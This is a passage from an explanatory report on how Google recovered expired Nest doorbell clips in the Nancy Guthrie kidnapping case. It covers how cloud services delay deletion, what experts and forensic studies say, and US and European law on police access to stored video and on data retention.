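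Google has said almost nothing about the case itself. It told The Verge only that it was "assisting law enforcement with their investigations", according to the copy of the article in techyes' *Nancy guthrie google nest cam video storage* (2026). TechRadar sent several emails and got no reply, and NPR had not heard back when Michigan Public (2026) carried its story. Some reticence is reasonable during a kidnapping investigation, since details of the recovery could be evidence. But publishing a general limit on how long expired clips can remain in Google's storage seems unlikely to harm the investigation.

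Android Central asked Google how it had recovered the footage, whether there had been a court order, and whether it securely erases Nest videos when they expire or when a user deletes them. The answer to the last question would matter to every Nest owner, and Google could give it without discussing the Guthrie case. Google had not replied when Android Central published its article.

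## How deleted video can survive in a company's storage

When an online service deletes a video, it usually hides the file first and erases the data later, sometimes after weeks. This explains in general terms how Google could still have had Guthrie's clips nine days after her camera recorded them. It is less clear where in Google's systems they were. The public facts best fit video awaiting clean-up or overwriting in ordinary storage, or a working copy left behind by processing software. A backup is less likely. The still reportedly from an earlier day probably survived separately from the clips.

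### From expiry to overwriting

The app gets its list of events from a database. Once a clip is too old, the database leaves it off the list, so the owner can no longer see it, but the video file may be unchanged.

The service then marks the clip as deleted. This is called soft deletion because the data stays where it is, with a label that makes other software ignore it. Companies like soft deletion because it gives them time to undo mistakes and because labeling data is much less work than removing it from a busy storage system.

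The clip then waits for a clean-up process called garbage collection, which runs at intervals. This process removes marked clips from the index that records where each piece of data is, and makes their space available for new data. The video is still on the disk until the system writes something else over it, which may take a while if there is plenty of free space. Nick Barreiro, a forensic analyst who founded Principle Forensics, told Gold and Stelter that he had found small fragments of video on hard drives months or even years later.

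Deleted video becomes harder to recover as the deletion process continues. Before the clean-up, an engineer with the right access may be able to find the clip and remove its deletion label. Afterwards, someone has to search the storage for pieces of video that are no longer indexed. Jones of George Mason University told NPR that the video is gone for good once new data has replaced it.

A large service also keeps several copies of the same data. Replicas are duplicates on other machines or in other data centres, so that one failure does not lose the data. Backups are periodic snapshots that engineers can use to rebuild a system after a disaster. Caches hold temporary copies that are quicker to fetch, and software that compresses a video or makes a thumbnail may create its own working files. Deleting the main copy does not immediately remove all the others. Replicas are usually deleted fairly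 soon afterwards, but a snapshot stays as it was when the service took it, and caches are cleared on a separate schedule.

Adam Malone, a former FBI cyber agent who now works at the advisory firm Kroll, described the system to Gold and Stelter as "layers and layers" of components. One might compress the footage and another might convert it for display, and each could leave data behind. He suggested that Guthrie's video might have been in a queue waiting to be processed. Jaron Mink, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told NPR that deletion can be difficult when a system's designers did not make it a requirement.

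### Google Cloud's published stages

Google's *Data deletion on Google Cloud*, last updated in May 2024, describes in some detail how the company deletes customer data from Google Cloud, the computing and storage service it sells mainly to businesses. The document does not mention Nest, and Google may handle doorbell video quite differently, but it shows how long deletion takes in a system for which Google has committed to a deadline.

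The process has four stages:

1. **Request.** The customer deletes a file store, a project or a whole account. Google can also start the process automatically, for example when a customer leaves.
2. **Soft deletion.** Google aims to mark the data within 24 hours. An internal recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, depending on the service.
3. **Deletion from active systems.** This generally takes about two months from the request, which is typically enough time for two major garbage collection cycles.
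4. **Expiry from backups.** Google's backup cycle is designed to finish within six months of the request.

The deletion times for active systems and backups match those in Google's general retention policy for consumers, so Google's consumer services may use a similar process. This does not establish that expired doorbell clips go through it.

Google gives Bigtable, a database that stores data as entries in enormous tables, as an example of why the third stage is slow. To overwrite deleted entries, Google has to rewrite the parts of the table it wants to keep. This takes a lot of computing, so Google does it at scheduled intervals, and deleted entries remain in storage until the next rewrite. If Nest stores its clips in a similar system, an expired clip could easily last nine days without anyone at Google having decided to keep it.

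Deletion from backups takes even longer because Google doesn't remove individual files from them. It takes snapshots of its active systems on daily, weekly and monthly cycles and retires each snapshot as a whole. New snapshots exclude data already deleted from the active systems, which implies that they may include data still waiting to be deleted.

### Deletion by destroying a key

Google encrypts the data its cloud customers store, so it can delete data more quickly by destroying the decryption key than by overwriting every copy. The encrypted data may stay on disks and in backups for months, but nobody can read it without the key. Google calls this method cryptographic erasure and uses it in Cloud Storage, its file storage service.

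If Google had destroyed the only encryption key to Guthrie's clips when they expired, its engineers could not have recovered the video from any copy encrypted with it. They did recover the video, so Google still had either an unencrypted copy or a working key.

Nest could still use this method. Google Cloud normally destroys the key only after any recovery period has ended, so a service that deletes data this way could still read an expired clip weeks later. A working copy might also have a different key from the main copy. To make a three-hour-old clip unreadable without losing the customer's newer video, Google would need a separate key for each clip or short period.

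### A worked example with invented numbers

Imagine a company that lets owners without a subscription see their clips for three hours, as Google does with some models. A doorbell records a clip at 1:47 a.m. on 1 February. All the other numbers here are invented, and none describes Google's systems:

- The company cleans up its main storage every 12 days and last did so on 31 January.
- A second data centre holds a replica. It also cleans up every 12 days, but last did so on 27 January. New data fills the freed space about four days after a clean-up.
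- Compression software leaves a working file, which the system erases after 24 hours.
- The company takes a backup snapshot at 3 a.m. every night and keeps it for 30 days. It leaves out files already marked as deleted.
- A thumbnail of the clip goes to a separate store, which keeps pictures for 30 days.

| Copy | 1 February, 4:47 a.m. | 5 February | 10 February (day nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main copy | Marked as deleted and hidden | Waiting for clean-up | Complete; clean-up due on 12 February |
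| Replica | Marked as deleted and hidden | Waiting for clean-up | Off the index since 8 February, but not yet overwritten |
| Working file | Still there | Gone | Gone |
| Backup | In that night's snapshot | In the snapshot | In the snapshot until 3 March |
| Thumbnail | Hidden from the owner | Still there | There until 3 March |

The owner lost access to the clip before dawn on the first day, but on day nine the company still has three copies of the video and a still image from it. The main copy would be easy to restore. Finding the replica would require searching through unlabelled data, and recovering the clip from the backup might require rebuilding part of an old system.

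Small changes to the schedule give different results. If the company cleaned up its main storage every five days, it would have released that copy's space on 5 February, and new data might well have replaced the video by the 10th. If it took its snapshot at 1 a.m., the backup would have missed the clip, because the camera had not yet recorded it on the first night and the company had marked it as deleted by the second. The owner would see the same three-hour limit in every case, and so could tell very little from it about whether a recovery is possible.

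### What the experts said, and what they knew

Most specialists reporters consulted described some kind of slow deletion. In CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*, the security expert Alex Stamos called it "a very lazy deletion mechanism". He thought the system would mark non-subscribers' video for deletion, the files might remain for days after that, and the service would not overwrite the data until it needed the space. He said the timing depended on the "exact implementation details", which he did not claim to know.

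Stacey Higginbotham, a policy fellow at Consumer Reports, told Riddle and Liedtke that the video was like an email in the trash. The comparison works for soft deletion but makes the recovery sound too easy, because people can open their own trash folder, but Guthrie's family couldn't reach an expired clip. Jones suggested to NPR that, to free up space, a company might move video from a camera without a subscription to a separate storage area and eventually delete it from there. Engineers would then have another place to look.

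Barreiro gave the fullest account of why the search might have been hard. In Tuohy's Verge article, *Why 'deleted' doesn't mean gone*, he says that the files were probably in fragments on servers around the world. He adds that the system no longer identifies files once it has deleted them, and "you're manually looking for them". Barreiro knows a great deal about recovering video from disks, having worked on recorded evidence in law enforcement for ten years, but Tuohy notes that he had no direct knowledge of Google's processes.

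Barreiro also raised another possible explanation for the delay, that Google found the footage immediately but waited for the right legal papers before handing it over. He thought this unlikely in such a prominent case, and CNN's source said the engineering itself took several days. But CNN relied on one anonymous source, and if Barreiro's alternative is right, the length of the delay is weak evidence of where the video was.

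Patrick Jackson, a former data researcher at the National Security Agency and now chief technology officer of the privacy company Disconnect, went further than the others. He told CBS News, repeating an old saying, that "data is never deleted, it's just renamed", and said that Google might mark an uploaded clip for deletion but never delete it. That is possible for some data, but it isn't sensible to assume this about a whole video service, because a company that never reused storage space would have to keep buying more.

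Jackson also suggested that Google might keep some clips on purpose. Most doorbell cameras can send an alert when someone tampers with them, he said, and Google's servers can detect when a device goes offline. If the last event before a camera went offline was tampering, the system could tag the clip as potentially useful to the police and keep it. He saw nothing in the terms of service to prevent this.

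There is no evidence that Google has such a feature, and the known facts count against it. A clip that Google had tagged and set aside should have been easy to find, but CNN's source said investigators did not know whether the recovery would work. A tamper tag also would not explain the earlier still, unless someone had interfered with the camera that day too, which nobody has reported. Jackson was describing something Google could build, and he presented it as a guess.

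Nikolas Behar, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of San Diego, gave a less convincing explanation of the delay. He told ABC 10News (2026) that devices at the house had lost power, which erases volatile memory, so investigators had to use forensic techniques on the devices as well as the servers. But investigators did not have the doorbell, and Patel said the video came from backend systems. Work on other devices in the house may have taken up investigators' time without helping to recover these clips.

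A Ring spokesperson, Emma Daniels, told Tuohy that the company was not familiar with the concept of "residual data". She said customers had asked Ring to help recover footage they had deleted, but "it's gone". Like Google's similar assurance, this may mean only that the company's support staff can't restore a clip.

### What researchers have recovered from other cameras

Forensic researchers have tested some of these ideas on equipment they could take apart. In *Forensic analysis of video data deletion and recovery*, Yoon and Hwang (2026) studied a Honeywell network video recorder, a box that stores footage from several cameras on a hard disk in the building. They connected eight cameras, recorded video under different conditions and copied the whole disk before and after each kind of deletion. By comparing the copies byte by byte, they could see what each deletion had changed.

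The recorder can delete video by formatting the disk, by letting recordings expire after a set period, or by replacing the oldest recordings when the disk is full. None of these methods directly erased the video. Expiry removed a recording's entries from the index and marked its space as free, but left the pictures on the disk. The recorder wrote new video after the existing recordings, so it did not overwrite expired video until the disk had filled up and it started again from the beginning.

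In their main test, Yoon and Hwang used a disk with about 45 hours of footage and a retention period of four days. After that period ended, they looked for video older than the earliest recording still in the index, extracted it and played it with ordinary software. They also recovered video after the other two deletions. Formatting made recovery less certain in the long run, because new recordings started at the beginning of the disk and immediately overwrote old footage.

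This is good evidence that video can expire in a real system without being erased, and it supports Barreiro's account of how disks work. It is much weaker evidence about Google, because the researchers had a single disk and could play the extracted video without finding a key. A fragment on encrypted cloud storage would look like random data to anyone without the right key. Google's engineers also had far more storage to search, although they already knew their own file formats, which Yoon and Hwang had to work out.

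Eichhorn, Gabel and Freiling (2026) examined nine home camera models from nine brands in *Every Frame You Take* and found that they vary a lot. The brands included Eufy and Reolink but not Nest, and one of the devices was a doorbell. The researchers put each camera in an enclosure facing a monitor and played a scene of people walking past a building to set off its motion and sound detection. Then they examined the camera's memory, its memory card, the phone app and the traffic to the company's cloud.

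Seven of the nine cameras uploaded pictures or video of detected events to the cloud, and none uploaded continuous recordings. After formatting the memory cards, the researchers could recover all the recordings from six cameras, some from the doorbell and none from the other two. Results from one brand therefore don't reliably predict results from another. The researchers could see what went to and from the cloud but not what happened inside it, so they could not tell how long the companies kept the uploads.

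A finding by Eichhorn and colleagues may also help explain the 2:12 a.m. detection in the Guthrie case, for which the sheriff said there was no video. The Eufy camera's memory card had a log with the time of each detected event, and several of the phone apps kept a similar list. These logs can show when a camera recorded something long after newer video has replaced the recording. A detection record without a matching clip is therefore quite ordinary and does not imply that someone removed the video.

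### Why a still might outlive its video

If the still without the backpack dates from an earlier day, as anonymous sources said, it is harder to explain than the clips, because a company that kept a three-week-old picture would seem likely to have kept the video too. But the picture might have survived without the video in several ways.

The simplest way is through pictures stored separately from the video. Apps show a small picture beside each event or in a notification, and a service may keep these pictures apart so that they load quickly. They also take up much less space than video, so the company has less reason to delete them. Eichhorn and colleagues found a small sign of this at another company, Tuya, whose large cloud platform is used by several camera brands. A Tuya message they decrypted had one field for whether an event's pictures had expired and another for whether its videos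 had, so the platform can treat the two separately.

A picture may also survive on a phone. Seven of the nine apps in the study left preview images or other cached media on the test phone, and the doorbell's app kept temporary pictures in a cache folder. The FBI was downloading data from phones in the Guthrie case by 3 February, and a phone that had shown an alert from the earlier visit might have kept the picture. But no official has mentioned this, and Patel mentioned only backend systems in his post.

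The third possibility is that the still is the last usable piece of a video that new data had mostly overwritten. In H.264, the widely used compression format that Yoon and Hwang describe, some frames are complete pictures. Most of the others record only changes and cannot be decoded without a complete frame nearby. One complete frame could therefore still be readable after most of the clip was overwritten, provided that some basic settings had survived with it. This would fit Reuters' report that the footage had to be "reassembled", although Google has not said which format Guthrie's camera used.

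Separate storage seems the most likely of the three because it doesn't depend on luck. It would mean the still's age is a poor guide to how long Google keeps video.

### Which explanation fits best

Slow deletion in main storage would easily explain the nine days, since Google Cloud allows up to 30 days for recovery alone and clean-up takes longer. It also fits the short clips, because these cameras save short event clips without a subscription. It explains less well why the recovery was difficult, because engineers should have been able to look up clips that were only hidden. They should also have found many other clips from the same weeks, yet the sheriff's department said in the week after the release that Google had recovered no other footage. In July, Patel said that any additional videos had been lost before the FBI became involved, according to *Nancy Guthrie case* (2026).

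Those objections are weaker if the clips were further along in the deletion process. After the clean-up has removed the index entries but before anything has overwritten the data, some clips will survive, more or less by chance. Engineers would have to search for them without knowing whether they would find anything. Encryption makes this harder than on an ordinary disk, because the engineers would need the right key as well as the data's location. Recovery would be more practical from a database like Bigtable, where deleted entries remain in files that Google's systems still manage and can decrypt until the next scheduled rewrite.

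A backup could also have lasted nine days, or even three weeks, and restoring an old snapshot of a large system to find one household's video would be slow. But Google tells camera owners that it doesn't keep backups of deleted history, and it would have little reason to back up video it intends to delete after three hours. A snapshot might also miss such a clip entirely, as in the worked example. Patel's remark about video in a cache, about to disappear, is also evidence against a backup, but weak evidence because he was speaking loosely.

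A cache or working copy best fits the officials' wording. "Residual data" is a natural description of a file that some intermediate program failed to remove, and finding it could take days if engineers had to check one component after another. It would also explain why so little turned up. But systems normally clear such copies quickly, so a clip that survived several days suggests an unusually long schedule or a fault like the stalled queue that Malone described. A single stalled queue would not easily explain the earlier still image, because it would have to hold a picture from January without also holding the video.

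On balance, leftover data in main storage and a stray working copy are about equally plausible, and both are more likely than a backup. The still could have come from a store of thumbnails with its own schedule, so neither explanation has to account for it. If Google found the clips because of a fault, or because they happened not to have been overwritten, another Nest owner's nine-day-old video might well be unrecoverable. If the clips were in a database that Google rewrites every few weeks, the same kind of search would probably work in many other cases. Barreiro thought that Google would "absolutely not" do such a search in a typical case, but that is a prediction about the company's willingness, not about how much expired video it has.

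The experts cannot establish what happened to this video, because none of them is known to have seen Google's systems or worked on the recovery. They agree that deleted data can linger, and both Google's own account of its cloud service and researchers' findings on real disks support that view. But the experts were all applying the same general knowledge to the same few public statements, so they are not independent sources on this case.

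## The law on obtaining doorbell video and on keeping it

US police can obtain almost any doorbell video that a company still holds in readable form, usually with a search warrant. It makes little legal difference whether the camera's owner can still see it. No general federal law sets a deadline for companies to delete expired clips, so the main legal question about Google's conduct is whether it misled camera owners. One of its assurances arguably did, but there appears to have been no lawsuit or official inquiry about it.

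### Four routes to stored video

The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, governs when an online service may or must give customers' stored data to the government. The Act bars services open to the public from revealing the contents of what customers send or store, unless an exception applies. A video clip almost certainly counts as contents. Account details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment have less protection, and police can demand them with a subpoena, which usually doesn't require a judge's approval.

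| Route | Who decides | What Google has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The account holder | Nothing; it may disclose the video |
| Search warrant | A judge | Hand over the data the warrant describes |
| Emergency disclosure | Google | Nothing; it may disclose the video |
| Preservation request | The police | Keep what it has, but disclose nothing yet |

The simplest way for investigators to get doorbell video is with the account holder's consent, but Guthrie was missing, and her children had no automatic authority to consent for her. A court can appoint a conservator to manage the affairs of someone who has disappeared, but that takes time. If a relative had set up the doorbell under their own account, as adult children sometimes do for their parents, that relative could have consented. Officials have not said whose account it was.

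Even valid consent might not have helped much. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* tells customers that they can download their own data and share it with anyone, but a clip that had expired from the app would presumably not be in the download. If a government agency asks Google for the data, Google wants formal legal process except in an emergency, even when the request is on the customer's behalf.

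To get a search warrant, police must describe the data they want and give a judge sworn evidence that it will probably help prove a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a state court's warrant can compel disclosure just as a federal one can, so the Pima County sheriff could demand the video without the FBI. If the FBI's late arrival hurt the investigation, it was because investigators lacked its technical expertise or influence with Google.

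The Act's text gives customers less protection than they get in practice. It requires a warrant for messages that a communications service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for files held by a storage service, police can use a subpoena or a lesser court order if they notify the customer. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails of any age, and Google now lists a warrant as the minimum for the content of communications, including documents and photos.

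The Act, as published on FindLaw, lets a company disclose video without a judge's approval when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay". Police can ask for the video, but the company can refuse. The kidnapping of an 84-year-old who needed daily medicine would surely qualify as such an emergency. Another exception covers evidence of a crime that a company finds by accident, but Google's engineers were looking for this video.

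A preservation request obliges a company to keep the evidence it already has for 90 days while police seek a warrant, and police can extend this by another 90 days. It does not let them see the video. A request on 2 February, for example, would have protected the data until 3 May, and a renewal would have protected it until 1 August. The sheriff's department could have sent a request within hours of the 911 call, but there is no public record of whether anyone did.

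It is also unclear whether a preservation request would have saved this video. Google describes preservation as setting aside a copy of specific information, and a copy of the account's contents might have missed leftover data in another system. Google would have had a duty to keep the video, but it might not have known where the video was, and routine clean-up could have erased it before Google found it.

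The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* that agencies often use preservation requests to stockpile private data in case they want it later. It says a request should at least be part of a continuing effort to get a warrant. The ACLU accepts that the risk of losing evidence can be a legitimate concern. A clip due to be erased is a particularly clear example.

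### Why a warrant reaches expired video

A warrant served on a company covers data the company has. The Act makes no exception for data that a customer has deleted or that has expired. If a warrant covers all video from one doorbell between midnight and 3 a.m., Google has to hand over a clip from 1:47 that is hidden from the customer but still on the server. If new data has already replaced the clip, Google can only answer that it has nothing. The customer's beliefs about the clip don't matter, because the police have served the warrant on Google and the judge has already decided that the search is justified.

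The law is less clear about how hard a company has to look. Another part of the Act makes the government pay the reasonable costs of searching for and assembling data, so Congress evidently expected companies to do some work. A company can also ask a court to reduce an unduly burdensome order. But a warrant for a stored file is different from a demand that engineers spend days reconstructing one. The best-known dispute about forced technical help ended unresolved in 2016, when the FBI found another way into an iPhone it wanted Apple to unlock. Google seems to have helped willingly in the Guthrie case, so the limits of its duty never came up.

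A company can design its systems so that it cannot give customers' data to police. In July 2025 Google moved users' location history from its servers to their phones, and it says it can no longer answer police demands for the locations of everyone near a crime. End-to-end encryption, in which only the customer has the key, would have a similar effect on video. Google did not offer it for Nest footage in 2022, according to 9to5Google's *Google feels it is 'important' to be able to share Nest Cam*.

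The Act may also have a gap. Its rules for storage services cover data that a company holds on a customer's behalf, solely to provide storage or processing. An expired clip does not fit that description well, since Google has stopped storing it for the customer and just hasn't erased it yet. A court could decide that the Act does not protect expired clips, which would leave Google freer to share them voluntarily. Customers would then have less protection for video they thought was gone than for video they had kept. A court could avoid this perverse result by treating a clip as the customer's until Google erases it.

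### Which route investigators used

The FBI probably used a warrant to obtain the video. CNN's anonymous source mentioned one, and Patel spoke of carrying out lawful searches, which suggests that a court approved them. Neither statement is conclusive, and "lawful" could also describe an emergency disclosure.

In February TechRadar guessed that Google had probably either handed over the footage voluntarily with the family's consent or waited for a warrant to protect itself legally. Consent is less likely to have been the only basis, because Google insists on legal process for requests made on a customer's behalf. Investigators may have used the emergency exception to get Google started and then obtained a warrant so that the video would be safer to use in court, which would also fit CNN's account.

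How the FBI obtained the video probably matters little for a future trial. US courts let defendants challenge a search only if it invaded their own privacy, and the masked person had no privacy rights in somebody else's doorbell account. Breaking the Stored Communications Act does not by itself make evidence inadmissible either. The method matters more to other Nest owners, who would want to know whether Google searched its systems on a judge's order or by choice.

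Michelle Dahl, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told Riddle and Liedtke that many camera companies' user agreements require a warrant or the owner's consent, but that there are plenty of loopholes. She said some agreements make the footage the property of the company, which can then share it at its discretion without telling the customer. Dahl was not speaking specifically about Nest, and Google does not claim that right in its published policy, though it does use the emergency exception.

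### Google's policy on requests

Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent death or serious physical harm, including in kidnappings and missing persons cases. The Guthrie investigation would have qualified as both. In July 2022 Google told 9to5Google that it had never used this power to share Nest footage, but thought it important to keep the option. By then Amazon had met 11 emergency requests for Ring footage that year, whereas Arlo, Apple, Wyze and Eufy said they would not share recordings without a warrant. Google's statement is more than four years old, so it does not show whether Google used this power in February.

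For other requests, Google's lawyers check that the demand is legally valid and try to narrow it if it asks for too much. Nest's *Transparency Report* gives the example of a warrant related to a crime that a Nest Cam may have recorded. Nest says it would check that the warrant was not too broad, and then that the data it was about to hand over fell within the warrant's terms. A warrant for one doorbell on one night should easily be narrow enough.

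Google normally emails account holders before disclosing their data, unless the law or a court forbids notice. In an emergency, it may delay notice until it learns that the danger has passed. A police warrant for stored content does not require notice to the customer, so notice depends mainly on Google's own policy. That policy offers little protection to an account holder who has been kidnapped and cannot read the email.

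Google's *Global requests for user information* counts 236,520 government requests worldwide in the first half of 2024, covering 510,794 accounts. That was 12 per cent more requests than a year earlier and almost 19 times as many as in the second half of 2009. Google disclosed at least some information in response to 82 per cent of them, compared with a low of 60 per cent in late 2016.

These figures don't show how often police obtain Nest video from Google, let alone video that had already expired. They cover all of Google's services together, and the FAQs explain what police can get from Gmail, YouTube, Google Voice and Blogger but not from Nest. Google counts an account more than once if several requests name it, and also counts accounts that don't exist. The 82 per cent includes cases in which Google refused most of what police wanted. The total excludes preservation requests.

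### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant. For decades, the government could argue under the third-party doctrine that this protection did not cover information people had given to a company, such as the phone numbers they dialled. If the doctrine applied to cloud video, customers would depend on the Stored Communications Act and company policy for protection.

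The Supreme Court weakened that argument on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia had served a "geofence" warrant on Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's, and prosecutors charged him. The justices ruled six to three that obtaining his location data was a search, even though it covered only about two hours and Google held it. They sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

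The majority compared location history with emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. Video from a person's own front door seems closely comparable. The majority did not rule on cameras, but its reasoning would make it hard for the government to argue that police can demand a customer's saved Nest clips without a warrant. The ruling would not have prevented the recovery in the Guthrie case if investigators had a warrant for her doorbell, because it does not limit what a warrant can reach.

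Expired clips are a harder case, and no decision appears to settle it. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026). He argued that people have constitutional rights in their private online "lockers", but that Chatrie probably lacked the necessary control over his location records. An owner has even less control over an expired clip, which they can no longer watch or delete. On the majority's approach, though, the owner has a good argument that someone who has read that Google deletes a video has every reason to expect that the police will not see it. Google argued in its own brief that the third-party doctrine does not apply to user data it stores.

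*Chatrie* may matter more for searches that cover many homes than for a warrant for one victim's doorbell, which has an obvious target. If police asked Google for video from every Nest camera near a crime, the request would be much more like a geofence warrant. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it is still unknown whether police can write a valid geofence warrant. The evidence against Chatrie will probably remain admissible, it says, because courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant that later proves defective.

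Google has already begun to fight another kind of mass search. In October, *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"* (Aldrete, 2026) reported that the company was contesting a demand for data on people who had searched for particular words, which police hoped would produce a lead in a homicide. The challenge suggests that Google does not automatically comply with every warrant a judge signs. It is weaker evidence of how Google would respond to a warrant like the one in the Guthrie case, which presumably concerned one household whose missing resident wanted to be found.

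### Whether Google misled its customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choices. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone. The FTC has brought several cases about data that customers thought they had deleted or could keep private:

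| Case | What customers were entitled to expect | What the FTC alleged | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, 2014 | Messages would disappear after a few seconds | Recipients could save them by simple methods, and videos stayed in an unprotected part of the phone's storage | No fine; 20 years of outside privacy assessments |
| Everalbum, 2021 | The photo app would delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts | It kept them indefinitely | No fine; deletion of the photos and of software trained on users' photos |
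| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Users could delete voice recordings | Amazon kept some written transcripts after deletion, and kept children's recordings indefinitely by default | $25 million penalty |
| Ring, 2023 | Home videos would stay private | Employees and contractors could watch customers' videos, and Ring used videos to train software without proper consent | $5.8 million for refunds; deletion of some videos and of work derived from them |

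All four cases ended in settlements, so they show what the FTC is willing to allege rather than what a court would decide. The penalties also depend partly on whether the FTC has the power to fine, which it usually lacks for a first deception. Amazon paid $25 million because the Alexa case included violations of a children's privacy law that carries fines. Google is more exposed to fines than most companies because a 2011 settlement order over its Buzz social network forbids it to misrepresent how it protects users' privacy. It paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking that order.

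Snapchat is a weaker precedent than it appears, although it also promised that video would vanish after a short time and left copies behind. Disappearing messages were Snapchat's main attraction, whereas Google presents the three-hour limit as a restriction on its free service, and most owners who dislike the limit probably want their video to last longer. Snapchat messages could also be saved by their recipients, the people the sender wanted them to disappear from. Nobody outside Google is known to have been able to reach Guthrie's expired clips without Google's help.

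The Everalbum and Alexa cases are closer to Guthrie's in one respect, because both concerned copies that stayed on a company's servers after customers had reason to think they were gone. In those cases, the FTC objected to the companies keeping data indefinitely, or in a second form after a customer asked them to delete it. Google is known to have had Guthrie's clips for nine days, and may have had a still image for about a month. Her clips also seem to have expired automatically, so they are not evidence that Google ignores deletion requests. The Ring case is more relevant to who inside a company can watch leftover video than to expiry. Google has not said who can watch its leftover video.

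Google can fairly easily defend its statement that a camera saves a few hours of activity, which then "expires and is deleted". Some delay before erasure is normal, as several experts told CBS News and other outlets, and Google's general policy discloses one. The delay might still surprise a reasonable customer, but that alone does not make the statement deceptive.

Google's assurance on its deletion page that a clip "can't be recovered" is harder to defend, even if Google meant only that it cannot restore the clip to the customer's app. The FTC looks at what an ordinary reader would understand, and generally does not let a qualification in one document cure a misleading claim in another. The assurance could also affect people's choices, because someone who deletes a clip that shows something private, or that they fear a former partner or the police might obtain, is relying on it. The FTC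 would have a reasonable case if engineers could routinely recover such clips for weeks, but a much weaker one if Guthrie's video survived through a rare fault.

The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair even if the company has made no misleading promise. In 2024, after a hacker stole data from the software company Blackbaud, the FTC accused the company of unfairly keeping that data for years longer than it needed. An unfairness claim requires substantial harm to consumers, so a few weeks' delay in erasing a doorbell clip, without a leak, probably wouldn't qualify.

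### Retention rules in California and Europe

Since 2023, California has required large businesses to tell people how long they intend to keep each category of personal information, or the criteria they use to decide. They also may not keep information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. Only Californians have these rights, so Guthrie, in Arizona, would not have had them, though many other Google customers do.

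Because companies have the option of giving criteria, Google could argue that its viewing limits and general deletion policy together tell Californians enough. A regulator might reply that customers cannot tell whether that policy covers clips that expire automatically. The regulator seems to have the better argument on disclosure, and Google could address it by adding one sentence. Whether Google keeps the clips for too long is a separate question that depends on why they remain in storage, which Google hasn't explained.

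California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce its rules on retention. Individuals can sue under the same law only over certain data breaches, not over retention. Arizona has no comparable privacy law, but its attorney general can sue under the state's general ban on consumer fraud. Arizona did so over Google's location tracking settings, and Google paid $85 million in 2022 to settle.

European Union law is stricter. Under the "storage limitation" principle of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The company must also tell people how long it will keep the data or how it decides this, and be able to show that it complies. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators,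 advises people who run cameras to erase footage after a few days in most cases. Keeping it for more than 72 hours requires a stronger justification.

By that standard, nine days looks long for a clip that the service offers for three hours. The recording's purpose, letting the owner review recent events, ended when the clip expired. But deletion takes time, and a company could reasonably argue that it must delete data in batches to operate a large system safely. That argument works for a documented schedule that the company follows, but it would not work for a copy that Google had lost track of, because a company cannot justify keeping data that it does not know it has. In Europe, the reason the clip was still recoverable would therefore matter more than the number of days.

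In 2014 guidance, Britain's data protection regulator accepted that companies sometimes cannot erase data immediately. It would tolerate the delay if they put the data "beyond use," which meant not using or sharing it, keeping it secure, and deleting it when they could. The regulator warned that a court could still order a company to produce such data, which is probably what happened to Guthrie's video. It evidently did not think that a later court order made the original delay unlawful.

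### Legal action since February

The most direct response came from the law firm Emery Reddy, which invited people who use Nest cameras on the free plan to get in touch and said it was evaluating whether Google's storage practices mislead consumers or break consumer protection law. It asked whether they had believed their videos lasted only a few hours, and what Google had told them when they bought the camera. The invitation, an advertisement for clients, cites the recovery of Guthrie's footage and the experts' comments on "lazy deletion", but offers no new evidence about Google's systems. It does not appear to have led to a lawsuit over retention.

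Unlike a regulator, each person seeking damages in such a suit would generally have to show concrete harm in federal court, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a risk of future harm alone is not enough. An owner whose expired clip sat unseen on a server for a few weeks may have suffered no loss. Owners could argue that they overpaid for the camera, given how it handled video, but many who bought one after reading that free clips last three hours would struggle to show that a longer-lasting copy made it less valuable. The lawyers' best chance might be to get far enough for a court to order Google to disclose its deletion schedules.

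Google and Ring also face lawsuits over face recognition, a separate issue from the recovery of Guthrie's video. According to Daily Journal's *Class action claims Google Nest cameras collect facial data without consent* (2026), a proposed class action filed in California in July alleges that Nest's "familiar face detection" stores digital maps of passers-by's faces without their consent, in breach of California and Virginia privacy laws. Ring faces a similar action over its Familiar Faces feature. The people in these cases do not own the cameras and never agreed to the companies' terms. Their claims concern measurements of their faces rather than video clips, so they would be just as strong if Google erased every clip on time. Google's feature also requires a subscription, so it would not have been running on Guthrie's doorbell.

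No regulator in the United States or Europe appears to have announced an inquiry into how long Google keeps expired Nest clips. An inquiry could still be under way, since the FTC does not normally announce investigations when they begin. Regulators may also see little reason to prioritize one, because the only known recovery of such clips helped the search for a kidnapped woman.

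## How the recovered video fed the backlash against Ring's Search Party

The backlash against Search Party was already two days old when the FBI released the video from Guthrie's doorbell, and the video widened it. Until then, critics had mostly worried about what Ring's cameras might one day search for. Afterwards they could also point to footage that a company had kept after its customer could no longer see it. Writers often treated these worries as one, although they concern different companies and technology. Their one real connection is that a company can search only the footage it still has.

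### How Search Party works

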